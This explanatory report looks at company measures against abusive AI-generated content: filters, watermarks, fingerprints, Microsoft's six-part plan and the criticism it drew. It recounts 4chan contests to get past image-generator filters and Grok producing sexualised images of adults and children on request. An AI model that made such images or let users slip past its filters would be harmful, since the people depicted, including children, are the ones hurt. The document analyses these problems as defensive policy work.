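# How AI companies try to limit abusive AI-generated content, and the evidence on whether it works

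## Abusive AI-generated content and what it means for a measure to work

Abusive AI-generated content is any image, video, audio or text that someone makes or alters with artificial intelligence (AI) and uses to deceive, defraud, sexually exploit or harass people. Realistic fakes of this kind are usually called "deepfakes". According to Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, the word first appeared in 2017, for videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. Making those early fakes took technical skill. With generative AI, meaning systems that produce new media on request, it now takes only a typed instruction or one uploaded photograph. The companies behind these systems have promised to limit the abuse. Microsoft's *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024), for instance, set out a six-part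 plan, from safety filters to new laws and public education. It is hard to say whether such measures work, because "work" can mean anything from a company signing a pledge to fewer people being hurt.

### Four kinds of abuse

Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a white paper for American policymakers published later in 2024, describes four kinds of harm and gives an example of each.

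Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, whether they come from a camera or an AI tool. Shortly before the 2022 Northern Irish elections, a stranger messaged Cara Hunter, a 24-year-old local politician, to ask whether she was the woman in an explicit video. The video was a deepfake, and it spread around the world. Hunter narrowly won her seat but felt the damage to her reputation would last for life.

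Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated material. In 2024, after a messaging platform reported his account, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing such images with an image generator. It was the first federal case over images made entirely by AI. This material can harm real children even when no camera was involved. Offenders alter old abuse images, which victimises survivors again, and large amounts of synthetic material can leave investigators unsure which pictures show a child who needs rescue.

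The third kind is fraud using a cloned voice or face. In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong branch of a multinational company joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes that criminals had made from public footage, and the company lost $25 million. Microsoft acknowledges that such elaborate schemes may not be the norm; impostors mostly use email, text messages and phone calls.

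The standard example of political deception is from Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate, Michal Šimečka, seemed to boast of rigging the vote. The recording was hard to rebut because election rules required politicians and news outlets to stay quiet for the last 48 hours. Šimečka's opponent won by five points, and nobody can establish whether the recording changed the result.

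Ofcom groups the same abuses by purpose, into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform. This shows more clearly than the list of four that fraud and political deception require a victim who believes the fake, while sexual abuse does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of research on AI risks, notes that child abuse material does harm even when everyone correctly identifies it as AI-made, and Ofcom makes a similar point about intimate deepfakes of adults. Ofcom judges, on evidence it calls limited, that non-consensual intimate content is one of the most common forms of deepfake online, and that women are overwhelmingly the targets. In a ten-country survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without their consent.

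### From the model to the viewer

No single company controls every step from a request to a finished image. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, identified eleven technologies that make AI-generated NCII possible, from training datasets to payment processors. One example involves most of them. Suppose a man copies a colleague's photograph from her social media page and uploads it to a nudify app, a service built to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude or sexual images.

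The app runs on a model whose developer could have kept sexual images out of the training data, made the model refuse requests for them, or made it add a hidden marker to its pictures showing that they are synthetic. The developer has fewer of these options if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or alter it without the developer's filters. Ding and colleagues point out that nudify apps do not specify which model they use, so outsiders often cannot tell which developer is responsible.

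The app's operator could also refuse the upload, but fake nudes are what it sells. Pressure at this point has to come from the app stores, web hosts, login providers, advertising networks and card companies that the app depends on. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites by the publication Indicator, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 and Google's sign-on worked on 53. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed for good after a service provider it depended on cut it off.

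Next the man posts the image on a platform, such as a social network. The platform can scan uploads, attach a notice, take the image down, or suspend his account. A search engine may then lead other people to the image, or to the app that made it, unless the search company removes or demotes those results. In one audit that Ding and colleagues describe, searches for nudify tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one such app in the first twenty results.

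The viewer comes last, and can check where the picture came from, choose not to share it, or report it. The woman in the picture may well be among the last to see it; Hunter, for example, learned of her video from a stranger.

Even a company that owns several links of this chain can leave gaps. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children at users' request and posted them in the comments on X, Musk's social network. On 9 January 2026 X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers. Journalists found that non-paying users could still use the same image-generation features through other interfaces, including Grok's website and mobile app.

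US state legislators have mostly targeted the individuals who create intimate deepfakes. Of the 63 state laws on these deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target a technology company or tool.

### Filters, marks, labels and fingerprints

Four technical devices recur along this chain, and public debate often confuses them.

A safety filter is software that blocks abusive requests to an AI tool or abusive outputs from it. One type checks the user's prompt before the model acts on it, and another checks the finished image before the user receives it. Neither can detect the user's intent, and Ofcom warns that filters struggle to tell a malicious request from satire about a politician. A filter's false-positive rate, the share of innocent items it wrongly flags, therefore matters as well as how much abuse it catches.

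A mark is any machine-readable sign that content is AI-made. It may be a Content Credential, which is a signed record of where a file came from and how it changed. An industry coalition called C2PA sets the technical standard for these records. A mark may also be a watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, such as pixel changes too small for the eye to notice, that software designed for that watermark can detect.

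A label is a notice that tells people content is AI-made or altered. A mark helps viewers only once a service reads it and turns it into a label. European law treats the two separately. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies providing generative AI systems must mark their output, while people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it, even if the provider has already marked it. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. The rules don't cover purely personal use, so the man with his colleague's photograph would not have to add a label.

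A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of media. Software compares it with a database of fingerprints to find copies or near-copies. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to find known child abuse images, works this way. So does StopNCII, a service that lets adults compute a fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, so that participating platforms can look for the image without receiving it from them. Fingerprinting finds only what somebody has already identified, and a newly generated image is not in any database. Child-safety professionals interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) said that the existing databases would have to change, both technically and in how organisations run them.

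### Five levels of evidence

Claims that one of these measures works can rest on very different kinds of evidence. It helps to rank the evidence by how directly it shows the measure's effect on the people it is supposed to protect.

1. **Adoption.** A company has announced the measure, signed up to it or switched it on. Pledges and press releases can establish this much.
2. **Technical performance.** The measure passes tests. A filter refuses the abusive prompts in a test set, say, or software still finds a watermark after someone has cropped the picture.
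3. **Operation in real services.** The measure functions on what people actually make and post, across the different companies that have to cooperate. In Ofcom research that IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, reported in July 2025, 85% of British adults supported AI labels on platforms, and only 34% had ever seen one.
4. **Effect on people.** Viewers believe, share or pay differently because of the measure, or would-be abusers give up.
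5. **Less harm.** Fewer people lose money to a cloned voice or find fake nudes of themselves in circulation, and the abuse has not simply moved elsewhere.

A measure can succeed at one level and still fail at the next. For example, a developer could adopt a watermark that survives every test, a platform could read it correctly and clearly label a fake nude, and everyone who sees the label could believe it. The woman's colleagues would still have seen a sexual image of her that she never agreed to. For this reason, Ofcom expects marks and labels to be less effective against demeaning deepfakes than against the other types. They might still help somewhat. A label would have answered the question that the stranger put to Hunter, though it would not have removed the video from anyone's phone.

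With fraud, changing what people believe prevents harm much more directly. If the employee in Hong Kong had known that the faces on the call were synthetic, they very probably would not have sent the money, so evidence that a warning changes belief is also good evidence that it prevents loss. The link is less clear in elections, because a voter may learn that a recording is fake and still vote the same way, or may never have cared about it. The same study result can therefore be much stronger evidence that a measure works against one kind of abuse than against another.

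### Why removal counts do not measure harm

Companies often report success as a total, such as a million items removed. This total belongs at the third level. It shows that a removal system is running, but not how much the system missed or how many people saw the material before it was removed.

Suppose users post two million abusive images in one year and the platform removes one million, leaving one million up. If users post five million the next year and the platform removes two million, removals have doubled, but the number left up has tripled. Removals can also rise because a company has widened its rules or bought better detection software, even if what people post hasn't changed.

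Removal counts also ignore how many people saw each item. Facebook (2019) argued that content does harm by being seen. A few posts may reach huge audiences while others reach nobody, yet an image that moderators delete after a million views adds one to the total, just like an image they delete before anyone opens it. Percentages can also mislead. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user flagged it, up from 23.6%, but cautioned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

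Meta, Facebook's parent company, prefers a measure it calls prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that were views of rule-breaking content. Its page *Prevalence* gives the example of a prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20%, which means 18 to 20 such views in every 10,000. This is a clear improvement on counting deletions because it includes what moderators failed to stop. However, it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, and for very rare material it gives only an upper limit. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to views, which is a poor fit for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because one view by an employer or a parent may do more damage than a thousand by strangers.

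Scam advertising shows why the number of removals is a poor measure of how much abuse remains. These ads do not necessarily involve AI, but the measurement problem is the same. Meta told Reuters in November 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. According to internal documents behind the Reuters investigation, which appears in full in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, users were shown an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts pieces of content and the second counts showings. Meta said that the documents gave a selective view.

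Meta estimated internally that scams and other banned ads made up about 19% of its advertising revenue from China in 2024. A special enforcement team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, which a spokesman said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. The spokesman also told Reuters that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese business partners over the previous 18 months. That period includes both the fall and the rise, but the total shows neither change. Outsiders cannot track such changes themselves because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* observes, no platform publicly reports how common scams are on its service.

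Complaints from victims are a more direct measure of harm, but their number also depends on how willing victims are to complain. Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That may well reflect fewer scams, but it may also mean that fewer people think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023, Meta's own safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. Embarrassment and fear of further harm keep other victims of fraud and abuse silent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Convincing evidence of a fall in harm would need a count of victims or losses that does not depend on who chooses to complain and is taken the same way before and after the measure. Preferably, it would also include a comparison with people or services that the measure did not reach.

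## Microsoft's six-part plan and the case for layered company measures

Microsoft published its plan on 13 February 2024, a few weeks after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X and other sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* had reported that the images came from the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer, the company's free image generator, to make sexual pictures of celebrities.

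Microsoft did not confirm the link. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* quotes a company statement that Microsoft had found "no evidence" that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content and had not managed to reproduce such images. It tightened its prompt filters anyway, "out of an abundance of caution". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told NBC that the company had a responsibility to "move fast", and Fortune (2024) cited 404 Media's finding that Microsoft had since closed a loophole. None of this proves which tool made the Swift images. Microsoft's failure to reproduce them is weak evidence either way, since its staff may not have known the wording that users had found.

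Eight days before the plan appeared, the network-analysis company Graphika gave a fuller account of where the images came from. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that 4chan users had for weeks held daily competitions to get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. The two targets partly overlapped, since VentureBeat noted that DALL-E 3 powered Designer. The filters therefore faced repeated attempts by an organised group.

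Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not mention Swift in the post announcing the plan, but he listed "harassment through nonconsensual pornography" among the threats. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Microsoft later published white papers for the US, the UK and the EU on its progress in the plan's six areas. The papers mostly report activity, so evaluating the plan requires working out what evidence would show that the promise in each area works.

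### Safety architecture and marks of origin

The plan starts with what Microsoft calls a strong safety architecture, for which it promised defences in the AI model, the platform through which customers reach it and the finished application. These include red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), classifiers, blocks on abusive prompts, automated tests and rapid bans for abusive users. By July 2024 Microsoft had built content filters into Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. It had also worked with NewsGuard, an organisation of trained journalists, to assess the risk of misleading images from Microsoft Designer.

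A company could test these defences well by hiring outsiders as persistent as the 4chan contestants to try to get around them after every major update. The share of their attempts that produces a forbidden image should fall over time, while the share of innocent requests that the tool refuses stays low. For bans, the useful figures are how many abusive images a user made before losing access and how many banned users came back.

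The second area is provenance and watermarking. Since the end of 2023 Microsoft has automatically attached Content Credentials to images made with DALL-E 3 in Azure OpenAI Service, Designer and Paint. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, labels content that carries them. If the Swift images came from Designer, they should have had Content Credentials when they were made, which could in principle have settled the argument about their origin.

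Microsoft conceded in the same white paper that no disclosure method is perfect, because people can remove marks or add false ones. It has since extended the approach. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes pairing Content Credentials with watermarks, and in July 2026 the company signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. To find out whether the marks last, researchers would have to collect AI-made images from the places where people see them, rather than directly from the generator, and count how many still carry a readable mark. They would also need to count the real photographs that wrongly carry one.

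### Moderation and cooperation

Microsoft's third promise was to find and remove deceptive and abusive content on its own consumer services, such as LinkedIn and its gaming network. Some of the more concrete steps came from other parts of the company, such as GitHub, its code-sharing site. In July 2024, GitHub was still consulting on a rule about deepfake tools. By the time of the UK white paper, Microsoft could report that GitHub had banned sharing software designed to make synthetic NCII.

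Bing, its search engine, began a pilot that used StopNCII's fingerprints to keep victims' images out of image search results. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company had taken action on 268,899 images by the end of August. This probably spared some victims further exposure. But StopNCII accepts both photographs and AI-made images, so the total does not show how many were deepfakes, and like any removal count it excludes images that Bing missed. A stronger test would count the abusive results in searches for a group of consenting victims before and after the pilot, and measure how long an image stays visible after the victim reports it. In May 2026, Microsoft also introduced a redesigned reporting process that covers real and AI-generated images alike, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft expands protections against AI-generated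 intimate imagery*.

Microsoft launched Azure Operator Call Protection, a service for phone networks, to fight fraud. It analyses calls as they happen, looks for patterns such as requests for a credit card number, and can recognise an AI-generated voice. If a call looks like a scam, the subscriber gets a text message, but the call continues. Subscribers have to opt in. This may be the easiest measure in the white papers to evaluate properly. A network could offer it to a random half of the customers who want it and compare how much money each half loses to scams over the following year.

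In the fourth area, cooperation with other companies, governments and civil society, Microsoft has joined many initiatives. In April 2024 it backed child-safety principles for AI developers from an effort led by the non-profit groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human, and it was one of 20 companies behind an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. It also joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about activity that breaks their child-safety rules. Its Digital Crimes Unit co-leads a project with the US Secret Service and the German federal police on criminals' use of AI.

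Of these, Lantern has the clearest test. If one company shares a signal about an abusive account, a second company should find and close a related account it would otherwise have missed. The number of such cases, excluding accounts the second company's own systems had already flagged, would be better evidence of whether Lantern works than the number of members.

### New laws and public education

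In the fifth area Microsoft promised only to contribute ideas and support new initiatives, which it had done once it published its proposals. Microsoft put three requests to the US Congress in July 2024:

- a federal "deepfake fraud statute" under which prosecutors could charge AI-enabled scams;
- a duty on providers of AI systems to label synthetic content with state-of-the-art provenance tools;
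- updated laws on child sexual abuse and NCII that explicitly cover AI-generated material.

The fraud statute and the updated abuse laws would apply to the people who commit the abuse. The provenance duty would apply to developers, including Microsoft. Because Microsoft already attached Content Credentials to many of its images, it would have had less to change than a competitor that did not. Microsoft goes further in *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU*, where it asks for a ban on removing or tampering with provenance data. It also asks the EU to widen its directive on violence against women to cover all non-consensual content.

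Some of what Microsoft wanted has become law. The Take It Down Act, a US law against sharing intimate images without consent, took full effect in May 2026, and Microsoft welcomed its new federal protections in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. It is unclear how much the company's lobbying contributed to the law. Evidence that the law works would be prosecutions that were not possible before, faster removal of victims' images, and surveys that find fewer victims.

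Public education is the last of the plan's six parts. Smith wrote that people need to learn that "you can't believe every video you see or audio you hear". Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education in May 2024, and Microsoft briefed parties and candidates across all 27 member states on deepfakes before the European elections that June. It also released a media literacy game for schools. More recently it has concentrated on scams against older people. Since May 2025, Microsoft has advertised an AI guide from Older Adults Technology Services, a charity affiliated with AARP, an American organisation for older people. By its count, the advertisements have been shown more than a billion times. A far more meaningful figure is the little over 3,000 people whom the charity's new hub on scams and fraud reached through training in its first month.

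A fair trial would compare older people who took the training with similar people who had not yet taken it, and ask both groups a year later what they had lost to impostors. It would also need to check whether the trained group had become too suspicious. Microsoft warns that malicious people can dismiss genuine footage of atrocities as fake, and a public that has learned to doubt every video is more likely to believe that claim.

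### What Microsoft's own reports measure

According to its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 "sensitive uses". Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions that year, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. These figures show that the company has put staff and procedures behind its promises. They cannot show how often its tools still produce abusive content, because they count reviews regardless of how thorough each one was.

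The report comes closest to answering that question in a case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, but Microsoft mostly describes the results without giving figures. Without safeguards, Image-1 produced a "limited set" of harmful images. With the filters on, a "small subset" of outputs needed a closer look. For Image-2, staff checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found only "a very small number" that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft's firmest claim is that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children.

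A sample of 2,000 images is reassuring about ordinary use, but it cannot rule out rare failures. Even if the reviewers had found nothing harmful in a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.15%. On a service that makes a million images a day, that would be 1,500 harmful images a day. The 2,000 images also came from private benchmarking, so they are weak evidence of what a determined group could get the public product to make. Microsoft says it made the child-safety filter stricter, accepting "some false positives", but again gives no rate.

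The developers named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for these two models. They did not include impersonation of real people, which fraud and political deepfakes depend on.

Microsoft's twice-yearly *Digital Safety Content Report* has a similar gap. It covers actions against child sexual abuse imagery, grooming, violent extremism and non-consensual intimate imagery, but it leaves out fraud and political deception, two of the four kinds of abuse that Microsoft set out to fight.

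### What other developers have promised

Other large developers have taken up parts of the same programme. Adobe has worked mainly on provenance. It founded C2PA with Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies in 2021, and worked on the Partnership on AI's guidelines for synthetic media. Google has joined C2PA and shares tools that help other companies find child abuse material. Meta supported the creation of StopNCII and has released fingerprinting software for photographs and videos. In February 2024, Microsoft praised Google and Meta for steps to support the C2PA standard. OpenAI supplied the model behind Designer, so its safeguards and Microsoft's protected the same tool. OpenAI also shares the cost of the education fund.

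With xAI, conduct is more informative than promises: it restricted Grok's image generation on X only after the flood of sexualised images there.

Microsoft's plan is unusually broad partly because the company makes models, rents out computing power, and runs a search engine, a professional network and a code-sharing site. A company with one product can make fewer promises and still protect people better, so the number of commitments is a poor basis for ranking developers.

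### The companies' case for layers

"No one measure alone will suffice", Microsoft writes in its US white paper, and it repeats the sentence in the UK version. It argues that abusers are persistent and keep changing their methods, so every barrier will sometimes fail and should have another behind it, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

In the image-generator case study, Microsoft first filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery out of the training data, which made the models less likely to learn to depict them. Testers then tried to make Image-1 produce harmful images with no safeguards running, to see what the model could do on its own. Next, they switched on classifiers that check both the user's prompt and the finished image. A "prompt enhancer", which rewrites requests before the model receives them, lowered the risk further. When internal tests turned up borderline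 images, the team added more detectors and tested again on a public benchmark.

A separate review found that the model might draw children unprompted, such as in a picture of people on a trampoline, so the team made the filter stricter. Applications such as Bing Image Creator add their own checks, including an AI "image judge" that examines each picture after the model makes it. After release, the company uses what it learns from flagged requests to update the filters.

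Layering is a good answer to the common criticism that people can trick prompt filters and remove watermarks. Either measure is still useful if another catches some of what it misses. The layers also don't have to stop everyone. The man with his colleague's photograph may give up after two refusals, even if a 4chan contestant would not. And the measures act at different times. A filter can stop an image from being made, a fingerprint can limit the spread of one that gets through, and prosecutors can still use criminal law against the person who made it. Anyone who judges each measure alone and expects it to be perfect will reject all of them.

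### When layers fail together

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that an image generator has three layers and that each, on its own, stops 80% of abusive attempts. If getting past one layer makes it no easier to get past the next, the share that passes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If three layers each miss 20% of attempts and their failures are independent, 8 out of 1,000 attempts succeed. But if every attempt that beats one layer also beats the other two, 200 succeed, the same number as with a single layer.

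Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a partial overlap lets many more attempts through. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared trick, 100 of the 1,000 attempts use the trick and pass every layer. Each layer also misses 100 of the other 900 attempts, but independently, so only about one of them gets past all three. Roughly 101 attempts succeed, or 10.1%, more than twelve times the figure for independent layers. Finding and blocking the shared trick would stop 100 attempts, while adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would stop about one.

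If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after five attempts would cut that to about 4%, if the user cannot open a new account. This is a strong argument for the rapid bans in Microsoft's plan. But attempts are not independent when people compete to find a working phrase and then share it, because once one person succeeds, the rest can copy the method.

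Adding layers can also increase the share of innocent requests that are refused. If three filters each refuse 1% of innocent requests independently, together they refuse almost 3%.

The Microsoft layers that work on the user's words probably share many weaknesses. A prompt filter, a prompt enhancer and an instruction that steers the model all interpret the same text, so a misleading phrase may get past all of them. A classifier that examines the finished picture is a better backup because it can recognise nudity however the user asked for it. It is still not fully independent if the same team trained it on similar examples, with the same idea of what counts as abuse. Removing sexual images from the training data works differently, since clever wording cannot easily bring out what the model never learned to draw. Bans partly depend on the filters, because filters that miss abuse cannot trigger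 a ban, and the company then has to wait for someone else to report it.

Measures run by other companies are the most likely to be independent of Microsoft's own. A phrase that gets past Designer's filters has no effect on a social network's fingerprint matching or its moderators. But independent barriers can each fail for different reasons, as the Swift images showed. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* describes how people repeatedly organise and create abusive material on Telegram and then distribute it on X, and the Swift images took the same route. An abuser who switches to an open-weight model or a nudify app also avoids all of Microsoft's filters.

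A label, by contrast, depends on the watermark, so the watermark can't serve as its backup. The developer has to add the watermark, the watermark has to survive until someone posts the image, and the platform has to read it and show the viewer a label. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the viewer sees a label only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Microsoft controls the first step for images from its own tools, and the last only on its own services, such as LinkedIn.

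## Three objections to relying on company measures

The case for layered safeguards depends on companies keeping them when they cost money, on abusers using tools that have them, and on the safeguards doing little harm to everyone else. Critics dispute all three points, but they also disagree with each other. Some want the law to require watermarks, while others think watermarks already do more harm than good.

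### Promises that cost money

David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams handling election interference and responsible AI. Those teams no longer exist. He called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" in evidence to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, 2024).

A safety filter requires staff and computing, and it annoys customers when it wrongly refuses their requests. The argument is that the developer bears these burdens, while most of the benefit goes to people like the woman whose colleague copied her photograph. She may never have used an image generator, so she cannot punish a careless developer by switching to a competitor.

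Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year, prevents $10 million of harm to other people, and saves the developer $500,000 in bad publicity. Society gains $8.5 million, but the developer loses $1.5 million and so has a reason to drop the safeguard. A law can change that if the expected penalty for dropping it is more than $1.5 million. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $15 million.

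Competition makes the problem worse. Harris recalls that in 2018 Facebook cut back viral videos so that its users' time would be "well spent". TikTok took advantage, and Facebook and Instagram are now trying to win back users with much the same kind of video. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because Facebook gave up something many people enjoyed, while a developer that refuses to make fake nudes mostly loses users it is better off without. The comparison fits better when a strict filter also refuses many innocent requests and sends ordinary customers to a laxer rival.

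The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a similar case about social media before image generators became widespread, concluding that "self-regulation means no regulation." CCDH's *STAR Framework* (2022) argues that hateful and false posts hold people's attention, which platforms sell to advertisers, so a platform that removes them pays for the moderation and loses revenue. The companies also hold most of the data, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they are keeping a promise.

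CCDH accepts that companies sometimes act under pressure from journalists, advertisers or governments, but says they don't sustain those efforts. Microsoft's changes to Designer and xAI's restrictions on Grok both followed bad publicity, which is consistent with this view. Such fixes also come too late for existing victims. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said of Grok that "belated fixes cannot undo this harm", according to South West Londoner.

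Critics of voluntary rules for the most advanced AI models make the same argument. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital Fairness* says that a company with an important model to launch may find it easier to rewrite its safety framework than to delay the launch.

Harris wants Congress to make AI companies liable for their products and to require provenance data that is hard to remove. Companies have asked for some of this themselves. Microsoft asked Congress to require provenance data, and MediaPost's *High Watermark* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft supported AB 3211, a California bill to require watermarks in AI-made photos, audio and video. Harris told the senators to expect such support. Technology leaders may want regulation, he said, but "they often do not want *that* regulation", and their lobbyists arrive at the last minute to change every "shall" to "may". Harris and Microsoft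 ask for similar provenance laws, but they disagree about how far to trust companies until such a law applies, and Harris doubts that companies will let one pass without weakening it. In 2026, after an audit of platforms' AI labels, he told Indicator that the voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

The companies' better reply is that laws are slow. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, but legislators moved its start from January to August 2026 and left the duties of large platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers for 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Microsoft began attaching Content Credentials to images at the end of 2023, more than two and a half years before the Act applied to anyone. Peter Wildeford also writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that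 a voluntary trial gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it.

Other opponents of new mandates have weaker arguments. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *California’s AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid* (2024), watermarks are too easy to remove for a law to depend on them. That may be true, but watermarks that companies add by choice are just as easy to remove, so the objection also counts against the voluntary promise. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026) that much of what Grok's users did was already illegal and that the authorities should enforce existing law. Prosecuting users may well deter them, but it gives a developer little extra reason to pay for a filter.

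A legal duty also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. The Center for Data Innovation puts California's fine at $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a violation that lasts a year. In the example above, a fine of that size would change the developer's decision only if the state caught more than four in five violations. Only state authorities can bring a case. Harris himself has warned of a similar weakness in another Californian AI law, which covers the most advanced models. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute quotes him saying that the law will depend on whether state agencies have the capacity to evaluate what companies report.

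### Abuse outside the companies' tools

A law that made every large developer keep its promises would still miss tools built for abuse. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) describe open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudify programs. They took the methods recommended in a 2024 report by NIST, the US standards agency, and asked which would work on these tools.

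Prompt filters would not stop nudify apps, because users upload a photograph and type nothing. Marking the images as fake would do little, since many of these apps already stamp their pictures "FAKE" or "AI-generated" and the pictures do harm anyway. Methods designed for child abuse material also transfer poorly. Every sexual image of a child is illegal, so a company can train or check its systems against databases of known material, but whether a sexual image of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which nobody can see in the picture. Ding and Suresh conclude that the usual measures are designed for malicious users of trustworthy tools, whereas nudify apps are themselves malicious. They limit their objection to sexual imagery and accept that marks are suitable for voice cloning and political fakes.

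Other researchers and campaigners therefore want to put pressure on the businesses that these tools rely on. If a nudify app can't advertise, fewer people hear of it. If it can't take card payments, curious teenagers have to work out how to buy cryptocurrency, and many will not bother.

The campaign My Image My Choice has petitioned to shut down MrDeepFakes and thousands of similar sites. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained to Microsoft that its site GitHub was hosting the source code of deepfake tools. Ding and colleagues report that US state attorneys general have written to search engines and payment companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Let's Stop Nudification Apps Together!* asks the public to report these apps. The group also uses the EU's Digital Services Act to seek data from large platforms and limit the apps' spread on them.

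The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on online harms, reports in *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that a few linked groups of operators often run many nudify sites on shared hosting, so one decision by a host could affect many sites at once. Payments are harder to block because many sites display familiar card logos but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Others take Telegram Stars, a digital currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, which gives those two companies some influence over these payments.

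However, the incentive problem applies to hosts, app stores and advertising networks as much as to developers. Apple and Google already ban nudify apps, but the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* says both offer dozens of them, and its *Dangerous by Design* says the stores' own search and advertising systems lead users to them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* points out that many of the companies serving nudify sites earn money from it. Even if the pressure moves to these companies, it will still take a law or constant bad publicity to make them act.

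Pressure on payment companies and app stores also does nothing to stop someone from running an open-weight model on a home computer. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, therefore calls for action by model developers and model-hosting sites as well. Developers have to act before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Hosting sites can still remove versions that users have adapted to make sexual images.

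Banned users may regroup elsewhere. After Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes. A nudify site that loses its host could likewise move to another. Ding and colleagues call the piecemeal removal of images, models and apps "whack-a-mole", and ask researchers to study how action against one part of the system affects the rest.

Developers can reply that filters still stop casual abusers. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* contrasts Grok with ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards and "have been far less visibly abused at scale". This suggests that filters help, but the comparison covers only visible abuse. Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, where anyone could count them, while researchers may never see a picture made in a private chat.

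Filters on popular tools may also be worth having even if nudify apps remain easy to find. Without these filters, abusers would have free, well-made alternatives from the largest AI companies.

### What the measures cost honest people

Filters and marks also affect legitimate users, who far outnumber abusers. Suppose 100 in every million requests to an image generator are abusive, and a filter catches all 100 but wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It would wrongly refuse 9,999 requests, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

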